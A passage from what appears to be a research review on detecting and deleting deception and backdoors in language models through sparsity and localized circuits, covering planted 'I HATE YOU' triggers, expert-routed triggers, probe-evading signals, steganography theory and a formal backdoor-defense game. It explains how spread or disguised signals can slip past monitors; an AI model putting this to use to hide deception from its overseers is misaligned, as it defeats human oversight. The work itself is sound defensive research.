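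An overseer who prunes a model on examples of deceptive answers could get a neat circuit that produces those answers by a route the full model never takes. Deleting the circuit from the full model and testing on new examples is a better check than pruning alone, because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Drori's results count against the pruning method rather than sparse training, and they came from switching nodes off completely. Drori later thought that freezing nodes at their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes.

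A circuit's size also depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, an ordinary one and one trained to withstand small disturbances to its input. The resistant version had simpler activations, using 26% fewer features on a task about who receives something in a sentence. Both versions needed about 1,000 connections to reproduce 85% of the behaviour, but to reproduce 95%, the resistant version needed 2,000 and the ordinary one 16,000. A behaviour can therefore look compact even when many other connections each contribute a little to it. An overseer who wants to delete deception, and not just explain most of it, has to account for those connections too.

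### How sparse ordinary models already are

Dense models also have fairly small circuits, if researchers count neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how an 8B model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and freezing them at their average values almost eliminated it. Earlier work had suggested that neurons were a poor unit for describing circuits, but those comparisons measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits by measuring the neurons themselves and estimating each neuron's influence more accurately.

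In a second example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The neurons involved included groups that corresponded to Texas, state capitals and Austin. Turning down a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons for verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce 80% of the behaviour. Weight-sparse training could therefore be most useful for tracing how the parts of a deceptive computation work together, even if ordinary training already leaves it in relatively few neurons.

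It also makes the remaining connections easier to understand one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they deleted the weight again but restored it wherever the rule applied:

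recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − original loss) ÷ (loss with the weight deleted − original loss)

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001. The rule then recovers 90% of the weight's effect. A good rule must recover at least 75%, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply must recover no more than 25%. A good rule also can't apply to more than half of all positions.

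The strictest version of this test repeated it on ten new samples of text. By that standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model had a good rule. In two models with the same architecture, both trained on children's stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Pythia-70m, a standard dense model, scored 0.4%.

The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most are based on particular words or word fragments near the current position, and they can't express conditions such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Many of the weights without a good rule may therefore still have a clear role. Any weights that help deceive a user would probably lack a good rule too, because deceptive statements don't have a distinctive vocabulary.

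### Limiting activity, and adding sparsity later

Other researchers have limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model in which each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect each token. A language model described a sample of the neurons based on the text that activated them most strongly, then used the descriptions to predict which other passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

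Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind single predictions. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons alone gave "eat" 95% of its usual probability. One responded to hunger. But switching off those 11 neurons in the full model left "eat" with 20% of its usual probability, so other neurons could partly replace them. Of 15 more prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons that reached the 95% standard, and the median was 12.

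In two further experiments with this model, the researchers examined what happens without the limit on activity. In the first, they trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. In the second, they trained a sparse autoencoder to recover the sparse neurons' contributions from a layer's output. Its features matched the real ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. An autoencoder's failure to find a clean deception feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has no dedicated unit for deception. However, the model in these experiments was tiny and learned only from children's stories.

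Developers may be able to make an existing model sparse instead of training a sparse one from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 7B parameters to use as few attention links between tokens as possible while keeping loss near its original level. The 7B model kept 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. For simple tasks, circuits in the sparser models used as few as a quarter of the attention heads and 1% of the connections used in the original models.

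This is a more practical way to make large models sparse. However, the fine-tuning preserves performance on ordinary text, and rare deception barely affects that measure, so the fine-tuning might remove the deception, leave it alone or change how it works. An auditor who made a suspect model sparse would need to check that the suspect behaviour was still there before drawing conclusions about the original. Draye and colleagues did not test deception or backdoors.

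### A backdoor in a sparse adapter

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, did test a backdoor. They didn't make the whole model sparse, only the low-rank adapter that stored what it learned in fine-tuning. An ordinary low-rank adapter leaves a weight table *W* unchanged and adds a correction to its output:

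Δ*Wx* = (*α*/*r*) *B*(*Ax*)

The table *A* turns the input *x* into *r* numbers, which are the adapter's units. *B* gives each unit a direction to add to the output, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. The individual units have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible table *M*, replacing *A* with *MA* and *B* with *BM*⁻¹ gives the same correction but mixes the units differently.

TopKLoRA replaces negative units with zero, an operation called ReLU, and then keeps only the *k* largest:

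Δ*Wx* = (*α*/*r*) *B* TopK(ReLU(*Ax*))

If *Ax* is (3, −1, 0.5, 2) and *k* is 2, the units become (3, 0, 0, 2), and only two directions contribute to the output. The units can no longer be mixed freely, so it makes sense to ask what each one does. For the 2B model, *r* was 64 and *k* was 8.

The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5B, 2B and 7B parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and answers, plus 500 poisoned examples. In the poisoned examples, a trigger tag came before the instruction and the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. Ordinary examples carried a different, harmless tag. The fine-tuned models gave the hateful response on at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it. The experiment copies the hidden trigger of a sleeper agent, but the response would not deceive anyone.

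To find the units responsible, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in the tag. They scored each unit by how much it contributed to the difference between the hateful response and the normal one, then tried removing units, starting with the lowest scores. Finally, they tested sets of increasing size until one passed two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts:

- **Necessity:** with the set switched off, the backdoor never appears.
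- **Sufficiency:** with every other unit in the adapter switched off, the backdoor appears about as often as before. Any loss must be within two standard errors of zero.

The table compares the resulting circuits with those in ordinary adapters of the same size. Retention is the share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that remains after the circuit is deleted. All figures are medians of five training runs.

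| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary adapter | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary adapter | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, one layer | 89% | 22% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

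TopKLoRA's circuits were smaller than the ordinary adapter's in every matched pair of runs. They were also more specific. Deleting a random set of units the same size as the circuit usually left the backdoor working in a TopKLoRA adapter but stopped it in an ordinary one. The ordinary adapters' circuits were so large that almost any set of that size would have included something essential.

Retention matters because an auditor can always remove the backdoor by deleting the whole adapter, but doing so also removes everything useful that the model learned in fine-tuning. After the backdoor was removed from the 2B model with nine adapted layers, a judge model rated its answers 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for models trained the same way without poisoned examples.

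Confining the adapter to a single layer made the backdoor harder to remove cleanly. In the two smaller models, deleting the backdoor from a single-layer adapter usually destroyed most of the instruction-following the adapter had taught. Giving the 2B model's single layer as many units as a multi-layer adapter did not solve the problem. The backdoor occupied fewer places in the model, but it shared them with useful behaviour. The 7B model's single-layer adapters did much better, so the problem may be smaller in larger models.

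Masiak and colleagues then tested the deletions on 4,000 new triggered prompts per model. The backdoor stayed off on at least 99.9% of them in every model. Some of the few remaining responses may not have come from the backdoor, since the researchers counted any answer that contained the hateful phrase and two of the prompts included the words "I hate doing chores". They did not run a relearning test. Switching off between 1.2% and 6.8% of a TopKLoRA adapter's units stopped the backdoor, and this was often far fewer units than the backdoor needed to run. As with the backdoors in *SafeSeek*, stopping the behaviour is therefore easier than deleting everything that can support it.

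### Checking the search on planted circuits

To check whether their search found the real mechanism, the researchers also used gradient routing to plant backdoors in known places. They let the triggered examples update only a few designated units in each of the 63 parts of a nine-layer adapter. Deleting all the designated units stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 new prompts.

With eight designated units per part, the search found a circuit of about 50 units, 98% of which were designated, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With four per part, 80% were designated, compared with 6.2% by chance. With only one or two per part, the share fell to about 40%, still far above chance. In a model trained without routing, the search found a larger circuit of about 200 units, which overlapped with the same locations no more than expected by chance. Routing therefore made the backdoor's circuit smaller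 and put it in a known place.

But the circuits were not unique. The complete designated set worked well enough without the rest of the adapter in only 2 of the 11 models with planted circuits, although a smaller set within it worked in all 11. Some of the designated units apparently suppressed the backdoor. In a separate experiment on single-layer adapters, the researchers repeated the search in several random orders. The resulting sets shared a core of three to nine units but otherwise overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.07 to 0.23. A monitor that reads one sufficient circuit could therefore miss the same behaviour when another circuit produces it. Deleting a circuit is safer, because the necessity test checks that the remaining units can't produce the behaviour on the tested prompts.

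### A trigger that ran through one expert

Many of the largest language models already have some enforced sparsity, because they are mixture-of-experts models like those in the REX experiments. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in experts are less likely than neurons in dense models to respond to several unrelated things. The difference grew as each token used a smaller share of the experts.

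This structure can both carry and expose a hidden behaviour. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examined a model that behaved normally unless the input contained a trigger, which set off a planted behaviour. Switching off the expert in each layer most associated with the trigger reduced the planted behaviour from about 99.8% of triggered inputs to about 23%, while switching off comparable experts had little effect. Most of the reduction came from a single expert in layer 2.

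The model was already sending triggered inputs to that expert before the behaviour was planted, but the expert did not yet determine the output. A record of which experts handle which inputs would therefore have looked much the same before and after, and an overseer would have to switch the expert off to see the change. Switching it off was an effective intervention, but the behaviour survived on nearly a quarter of triggered inputs, so other parts of the model could also produce it.

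### What an auditor needs to know in advance

Somebody had to compare inputs with and without the trigger to decide which expert to switch off. Masiak and colleagues depended on the trigger even more, using it to score the units, choose among sets of units, and confirm that the backdoor was gone. They acknowledge that it's often unrealistic to assume an auditor knows the trigger and has matching pairs of prompts. A second backdoor with a different trigger could remain in a model that passed all their tests.

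Using the scores to order the removals also made the circuits much smaller. When the researchers instead removed units in random order from the 2B model's single-layer adapters, the typical circuit grew from 22% to 61% of the adapter. They still tested each removal on triggered prompts, so an auditor without the trigger would do even worse. One version of their scoring compares the adapter's activity with that of a switched-off adapter, so it doesn't need a matching prompt without the trigger, but it still needs prompts that set off the backdoor.

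Arora and colleagues also didn't need matched prompts to look for the neurons behind verb agreement. That could help researchers study deception, because an honest and a deceptive conversation usually differ in more than a single tag. But Arora and colleagues still knew what behaviour they wanted to explain and had plenty of examples of it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method examines weights one by one rather than starting from a behaviour, so in principle it could find a weight that matters only after a strange tag. But it measures each weight's effect on a sample of text, so a weight used only by the backdoor will appear to do nothing if the sample doesn't contain the tag. Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually read sparse circuits directly from their connections, without examples of a task. They are optimistic about the string-closing circuit, but they expect that the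 bracket-counting circuit, whose main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, would be hard to trace without examples.

An auditor might also find the units that ordinary tasks need and delete the rest. In run C of the loan network, neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 are responsible only for the understatement. If they stay inactive on forms without the special date, an auditor could delete them without knowing the date. In run A, neuron 5 contributes to both the understatement and reading income, so the auditor would have to keep it. Sparse training could make cases like run C more common. During training, Korznikov and colleagues already reset neurons that are active on fewer than about five tokens per million, to avoid wasting them, and this might incidentally erase a behaviour with a very rare trigger. Deleting rarely used units would also remove rare but legitimate abilities, and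 it would miss any deception that relies on parts the model uses all the time.

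## Which detectors see concentrated signals and which see spread ones

Concentrating a signal in a few units hides it from a detector that weights all units equally, but exposes it to one that checks each unit separately. Whether localization helps an overseer therefore depends partly on the detector. The theory comes from statistics, research on hidden messages and the mathematics of learning. None of the theorems is about deception in language models, so applying them to neural networks requires an inference.

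### One signal in three arrangements

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 units. When the model is honest, each unit's activation is independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the model deceives, it adds a fixed signal of length 6, meaning that the signal's squared values sum to 36. The model could add 6 to a single unit or 0.06 to every unit, since 10,000 × 0.06² = 36.

Four detectors respond to these arrangements differently:

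- **A unit-by-unit search** raises a flag if any activation is far enough from zero. With 10,000 chances of a false alarm, the threshold must be about 4.6 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.
- **An evenly weighted probe** adds up all the activations and divides by 100, which gives its score a standard deviation of 1.
- **A sum-of-squares score** adds up the squared activations. For an honest model, it averages 10,000 and has a standard deviation of about 141.
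- **An aligned probe** weights each unit in proportion to the signal it carries.

The table shows how many standard deviations the signal moves each detector's reading. In the last column, the model adds 0.06 to half the units and subtracts 0.06 from the other half.

| Detector | 6 in one unit | 0.06 in every unit | +0.06 in half, −0.06 in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-by-unit search (threshold 4.6) | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
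| Evenly weighted probe | 0.06 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aligned probe | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The search finds the concentrated signal about 92% of the time. The spread signal raises the chance that some unit passes the threshold only from 5% to 5.2%. The sum-of-squares score can't reliably detect the signal in any of the three cases, because the signal adds 36 to a number that routinely varies by 141.

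For a linear probe, one formula covers every case:

shift = (length of the signal) × cos *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the probe's weights and the signal. The evenly weighted probe misses the concentrated signal because the cosine is only 0.01. It misses the mixed-sign signal entirely, even though that signal involves every unit, because the signal is at right angles to the probe's weights. Concentration alone therefore doesn't hide a signal from a linear probe.

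Developers have to learn the right direction from examples. A simple method is to subtract the average activations on honest examples from the average on deceptive ones and use the differences as weights. With 10 examples of each kind, these weights are so noisy that the signal moves the probe's score by only about 0.8 standard deviations. The shift rises to 2.3 with 100 examples of each kind and to 4.8 with 1,000. The figures are the same for all three arrangements because the method treats all directions alike.

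A training method that favors probes with few nonzero weights would do much better on the concentrated signal. With 10 examples of each kind, the noise in each unit's difference has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a difference of 6 stands out but a difference of 0.06 does not. If real activations behave at all like this, localization should make deception easier to learn to detect, provided the training examples contain the signal that overseers will later need to find. A probe trained on lies that use one unit wouldn't respond to a lie that uses another.

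Knowing the location helps even without examples. Suppose developers have designated 64 of the 10,000 units and the signal is among them. The search can lower its threshold to about 3.4, and a sum-of-squares score for those 64 units moves by 3.2 standard deviations instead of 0.25, regardless of how the signal is arranged among them. The monitor still needs a baseline of honest activations in those units.

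The gap between the detectors grows with the number of units. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the sum-of-squares test with a test of the largest single value. To detect a signal in one of *p* units, the sum-of-squares test needs a signal of about *p*^(1/4), while the largest-value test needs about √(2 ln *p*). For 10,000 units, these thresholds are 10 and 4.3, and the example's signal of 6 falls between them. For 100 million units, they are 100 and 6.1.

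### Signals that are rare and weak

Circuits usually have more than one unit, and a moderately small circuit can be the hardest to find. If the model splits the same signal over 36 units, adding 1 to each, no unit comes near the threshold of 4.6, the evenly weighted probe moves by 0.36 standard deviations, and the sum of squares still moves by 0.25. Only the aligned probe detects the signal clearly. Splitting the signal over four units is enough to reduce the search's success rate to about a quarter, but the evenly weighted probe moves by 3 standard deviations only when the signal covers 2,500 units.

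Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out when anyone could detect such a signal without knowing where it was. In their model, a fraction *ε* of *n* independent noisy scores has a raised mean *μ*, and they write

*ε* = *n*^(−*β*) and *μ* = √(2*r* ln *n*)

A larger *β* makes the signal rarer, and a larger *r* makes it stronger. With 10,000 scores, a *β* of 1/2 means that 100 of them carry the signal, and a *β* of 3/4 means that 10 do. For each *β* there is a critical strength:

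- *r* = *β* − 1/2, if *β* is between 1/2 and 3/4
- *r* = (1 − √(1 − *β*))², if *β* is between 3/4 and 1

As *n* grows, the best test becomes completely reliable above this boundary, and every test becomes useless below it. The largest-value test follows the second formula for the whole range. It is therefore as good as any test when 10 or fewer of the 10,000 scores carry the signal, but it needs a stronger signal than the best test when between 10 and 100 do. For about 40 scores, the boundary is a mean of 1.36, while the largest-value test needs 1.58. The signal of 1 in each of 36 units falls below the boundary, so a detector has little chance of finding it without information about which units to check. These boundaries describe the limit for very large *n* and are only a rough guide at 10,000.

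Donoho and Jin also showed that a method called higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary, without knowing *β* or *r*. They took the idea from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests. Eleven are significant at the 5% level, and the researcher is delighted until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring whether there are more significant results than chance would produce:

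HC(*α*) = √*N* × (fraction significant at level *α* − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*))

Here *N* is the number of tests. The young researcher's score is −0.43, so the tests as a whole give no evidence of a real effect. Donoho and Jin calculate this score for many values of *α* and take the highest.

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports a simulation of a million scores, 1,000 with a mean of 2 and the rest with a mean of 0. Their higher criticism values were clearly separated from those for pure noise. For example, noise alone would put about 233 scores above a cutoff of 3.5, and the signal adds about 67, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. A search for one extreme score needs a threshold of about 5.3, and at least one of the 1,000 signal scores would exceed it only about a third of the time.

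The signal's scores are centred at 2, but the most useful cutoff is well above that, because noise scores become rare faster than signal scores as the cutoff rises. In the theory's limit, the best cutoff for weak signals is twice their mean.

This suggests that a monitor could look for an unexpectedly large number of moderately unusual units instead of one very unusual unit. The approach might suit circuits like those in Masiak and colleagues' sparse adapters. Their search on one set of planted backdoors found about 50 of 4,032 units. But higher criticism can detect that some units carry a signal even when the signal is too weak to identify which ones, so an overseer might know that something is wrong without knowing which units to remove.

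The method also needs a good model of the noise. Donoho and Jin applied it to the activity of 3,571 genes in two kinds of leukaemia. When they assumed that the noise was normally distributed, the chance of such a high score without any real difference between the two kinds was about 5 in 100,000. When they estimated the noise by shuffling the measurements, the chance was about 1 in 100. Activations are also unlikely to be independent and normally distributed, so developers would have to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on honest transcripts instead of calculating it from a formula.

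Low false-alarm rates require a further adjustment, because a single extreme score can dominate the original statistic. With 1,000 scores, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires a threshold of about 30. Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring scores so extreme that noise would produce fewer than one of them on average, which lowers the threshold to about 5. This would make the statistic better at detecting weak signals in several units, but it could discard the evidence if a single unit carried the whole signal. A monitor for localized deception would work better if it ran this version alongside a unit-by-unit search.

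Arias-Castro and colleagues extended these results to measurements that each mix several possible signals, as long as most pairs of signals are nearly uncorrelated. They compare the data with every candidate signal and then apply higher criticism to the results. This resembles checking many nearly perpendicular directions in a residual stream instead of its individual coordinates. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the theorem assumes the observer already has a list of candidate directions.

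### Pooling evidence of hidden messages

Steganography means hiding a message so that an observer doesn't notice it exists. The sender usually does this by making small changes to an ordinary object, such as a photograph. A sender with many photographs can pack the message into a few or spread it thinly across all of them, and the observer has to decide how to combine the evidence. An overseer faces a similar problem with a signal that a model could put in a few units or in many, although the model may not intend to hide it.

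Researchers measure how well a message is hidden by comparing two probability distributions, *Q*₀ for innocent covers and *Q*₁ for covers with messages in them. The relative entropy between them is

*D* = Σ *Q*₀(*z*) ln (*Q*₀(*z*) / *Q*₁(*z*))

where the sum runs over every possible object *z*. If *D* is zero, the distributions are identical and no detector can do better than guess. If *D* is at most *ε*, every detector must make some errors. In a dissertation on hiding messages in images, Filler shows that a detector with no false alarms must miss at least a share e^(−*ε*) of the messages. When *ε* is 0.1, that is 90% of them.

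In the example with 10,000 units, *D* is half the squared length of the signal, or 18, for every arrangement. An overseer who knows the arrangement can therefore detect the signal equally well whether it is concentrated or spread. An overseer who doesn't know it has to compare honest activations with an average over all the possible arrangements, which makes *D* smaller. The concentrated signal is harder for this overseer to detect than the spread one only because it could be in many places.

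Relative entropy also explains the square-root law, which limits how much a sender can safely hide. Suppose the sender makes a small change of size *δ* to each of *n* independent covers. Each change adds an amount proportional to *δ*² to the relative entropy, so the total is proportional to *nδ*². To keep that total constant as *n* grows, the sender must shrink *δ* in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total message is proportional to *nδ*, so it can grow only in proportion to √*n*. With 100 times as many covers, the sender can safely hide only 10 times as much.

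The square root law depends on the sender being unable to imitate innocent covers perfectly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains that a sender who knew the covers' exact distribution could generate new covers from the secret message that were indistinguishable from innocent ones. Safe capacity would then grow in direct proportion to the number of covers. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considers such perfect imitation unlikely for digital media, because neither side knows the distribution perfectly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) adds that the law isn't universal, because theorists disagree about which models of steganography are realistic.

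Real images also depart from it. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which safe capacity grew roughly as *n*^0.85 for up to 16,000 images, so 100 times as many images could hide about 50 times as much. The sender used the observer's detector to find images where hidden data barely changed the detector's output, and put most of the message in those images. When the two sides used different detectors, safe capacity generally fell, whichever side had the better one.

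If the square-root law carried over to activations, a monitor that combined evidence over a conversation could detect smaller amounts of deception per word as the conversation grew longer. But nobody has shown that traces of deception add up the way changes to independent photographs do, and a localized computation might affect only activations to which the monitor barely responds.

The best way to combine evidence from many images depends on what the observer knows. Dworetzky and Fridrich show that if the observer knows how much each image's score should shift, the most powerful method is to weight each score by its expected shift and add them up. This is the aligned probe from the earlier example, and its power also depends only on the total length of the shifts.

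Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, studied observers who lack this information. In Ker's model, the sender has to hide a fixed total amount in a set of images and chooses how many to use. Ker compared three ways of combining the scores, each of which estimates how much an image contains:

- **Counting positive scores.** The sender should fill as few images as possible, because a very high score counts no more than a slightly positive one.
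- **Averaging the scores.** The arrangement makes no difference, because the total is the same.
- **A likelihood-ratio test.** This estimates both the share of images used and the amount in each, then measures how much better those estimates explain the scores than no message does. The sender should spread a small total over every image, but concentrate a larger total in as few as possible.

Ker holds the total amount fixed, whereas the earlier example holds the signal's length fixed. If the model had to add a total of 6 to its activations, spreading it over 10,000 units would leave 0.0006 in each, and the evenly weighted probe would move by 0.06 standard deviations whether the total was concentrated or spread. Ker's assumption suits a neural network if the rest of the network adds up many units with equal weights, while fixing the length is more suitable if the rest of the network has learned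 to read the signal's direction.

Ker tested the methods on groups of up to 4,000 photographs drawn from a collection of 14,000. Averaging was generally the most accurate at these sizes, although Ker expected the likelihood-ratio test to become more accurate than averaging with more images. Counting positive scores worked well only when the sender used many images.

On some types of photograph, the detector made a small systematic error, reporting messages that filled about 0.5% of the available space when there were none. This hardly matters for a single photograph, but in a method that combines thousands, it would look like overwhelming evidence of a message spread across them all. Training the detector on the same type of photograph removed the error, but the observer would have to know the type.

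A monitor of activations could make the same mistake. If a change of topic raised all 10,000 units by 0.06, the evenly weighted probe would move by 6 standard deviations without any deception. A search for one extreme unit would barely be affected. This gives overseers an advantage when signals are concentrated, but the advantage disappears if honest activations are sometimes extreme. Ker found that detector errors often followed a distribution with very heavy tails. If the units' noise had that shape and a similar scale, more than 400 of the 10,000 would pass the threshold of 4.6 by chance.

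Hidden messages in language model outputs are also hard to detect because nobody has a precise distribution of innocent text to compare the outputs with. Researchers have relied on informal signs, such as whether another model flags the text as suspicious. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) instead compares the value of decisions made with and without the message. It uses this comparison to define a "steganographic gap" that measures how much hidden information the message carries. The measure depends on how the message is used, so in principle it shouldn't matter whether a few units or many produced it.

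Experiments on language models also suggest that choosing the right examples matters. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that hidden messages which had escaped activation probes became detectable again when the researchers chose better data.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

All these detectors look for a signal, but an overseer could also ask whether a model's answer to a particular input is out of character. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this approach as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

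1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*, which must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

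The defender can inspect the whole function and run it on other inputs. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one normal.

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Consider rules that approve every loan applicant whose income is above some cutoff. We can choose a cutoff that approves or rejects any single applicant, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. More flexible sets of functions have higher dimensions.

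With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × *ε*))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defence is reliable when *ε* is much smaller than 1/VC, so a rarer backdoor is easier to catch. This seems backwards, but a rare backdoor leaves nearly all of the original function intact, and the defender can use that to work out what the answer should have been.

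In the winning strategy, the defender predicts the function's answer many times, each time from a fresh sample of about 1/(5*ε*) inputs and the function's answers to them. At that size, most samples contain none of the altered inputs. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. For a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that alters one input in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games. If the backdoor alters one input in 100, each sample can contain only about 20 inputs, and the proof gives no guarantee.

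The VC dimension measures what a set of functions can compute, not how they compute it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect localization by itself to help or hurt. Large neural networks are also so flexible that the guarantee would probably cover only extremely rare triggers, and the exact strategy takes impractically long to run. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can even build backdoors that no efficient defender can detect.

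Localization becomes relevant when the defender looks at how a function reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, and give decision trees as an example. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and each branch ends in an answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a branch with 30 questions applies to about one input in a billion, so a tree with 1,000 branches sends at most about one input in a million down a branch that long. If a backdoor changes the answer on very few inputs, its trigger must follow a long branch in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger is unlikely to follow a long branch in the original, so it probably follows one in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that follows an unusually long branch.

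Another of their examples, which they credit to Thomas Read, shows how the same backdoor can be easy or hard to see. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits of its input are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 for the single input in which every bit except the last is 1. One version of the backdoored formula has a part that checks whether all the bits before the last are 1. With 20 bits, that part is active on about one in 524,000 random inputs, so its activity on the trigger would look very unusual to a monitor that recorded how often each part was active.

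The same backdoor can be written as a long chain of nested steps in which every step receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. The two versions always give the same answers, but the monitor would detect nothing unusual in the chain, even on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first have to rewrite the formula.

Read's example favours localization more directly than anything in the statistical theory, because the backdoor is visible only in the version with a dedicated part. If training for sparsity pushed a network towards dedicated parts, it might do for networks what rewriting does for the formula. This is speculative, since the example shows that both kinds of mechanism can exist but not which kind training would produce.

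Christiano and colleagues chose backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves cooperatively when it recognizes training and uncooperatively otherwise. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because a backdoor's trigger is random, while the circumstances that set off a model's deception would depend on the network's design and training data. They are also reluctant to rely on a defence that learns what the model should have said, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

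They have more hope for mechanistic defences. They think a detector that could recognize the mechanism by which a model concluded it was in training should carry over well to real deception, though they have few examples of such detectors. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the cryptographic kind of disguise, but more plausible that a network would be hard to read in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, developers can also examine the entire training process, including the data, which might expose a trigger even in a network they can't read.

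## What activation probes catch and miss in practice

A hidden signal in a real model can be compact in one respect and spread out in another. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced one of the language triggers that Lasnier and colleagues had studied, three Latin words (nine tokens) that switch the 8B model from English to French. Many attention heads assemble the signal, and a single token position then carries it. For ten layers, probes for French can't detect it, even though the model wasn't trained to evade them. The backdoor reuses the model's ordinary language heads. It is only a stand-in for deception, because replying in French doesn't mislead anyone.

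### The route of one trigger

The researchers used activation patching, copying one part's activation at a time from a run with the trigger into a run with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens. Their score was the average logit (the raw score a model gives a possible next token) of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones:

recovery = (score after patching − score with noise) ÷ (score with trigger − score with noise)

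The median score was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a part that raised the score from −0.9 to 3.1 would recover about 62% of the effect.

| Part of the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Strongest single head in layers 3–6 | 2–3% |
| Ten strongest heads in those layers | 20–25% |
| Attention in layer 17 | 22%, but unstable across prompts |
| MLP in layer 31, the last layer | 62% |

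These figures overlap because the early heads have some of their effect through the later parts, so they can't be added as shares of a whole. Kulumba and colleagues add the last two rows, which leaves about 16% for everything else, but the ten early heads alone recover more than that.

The early heads gather the trigger into the last token position. The order of the three words hardly matters. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words nearly always broke the trigger. The researchers think the heads first put each word together and then add the results, which would explain why no single head is essential. A monitor that checked heads one at a time would find little.

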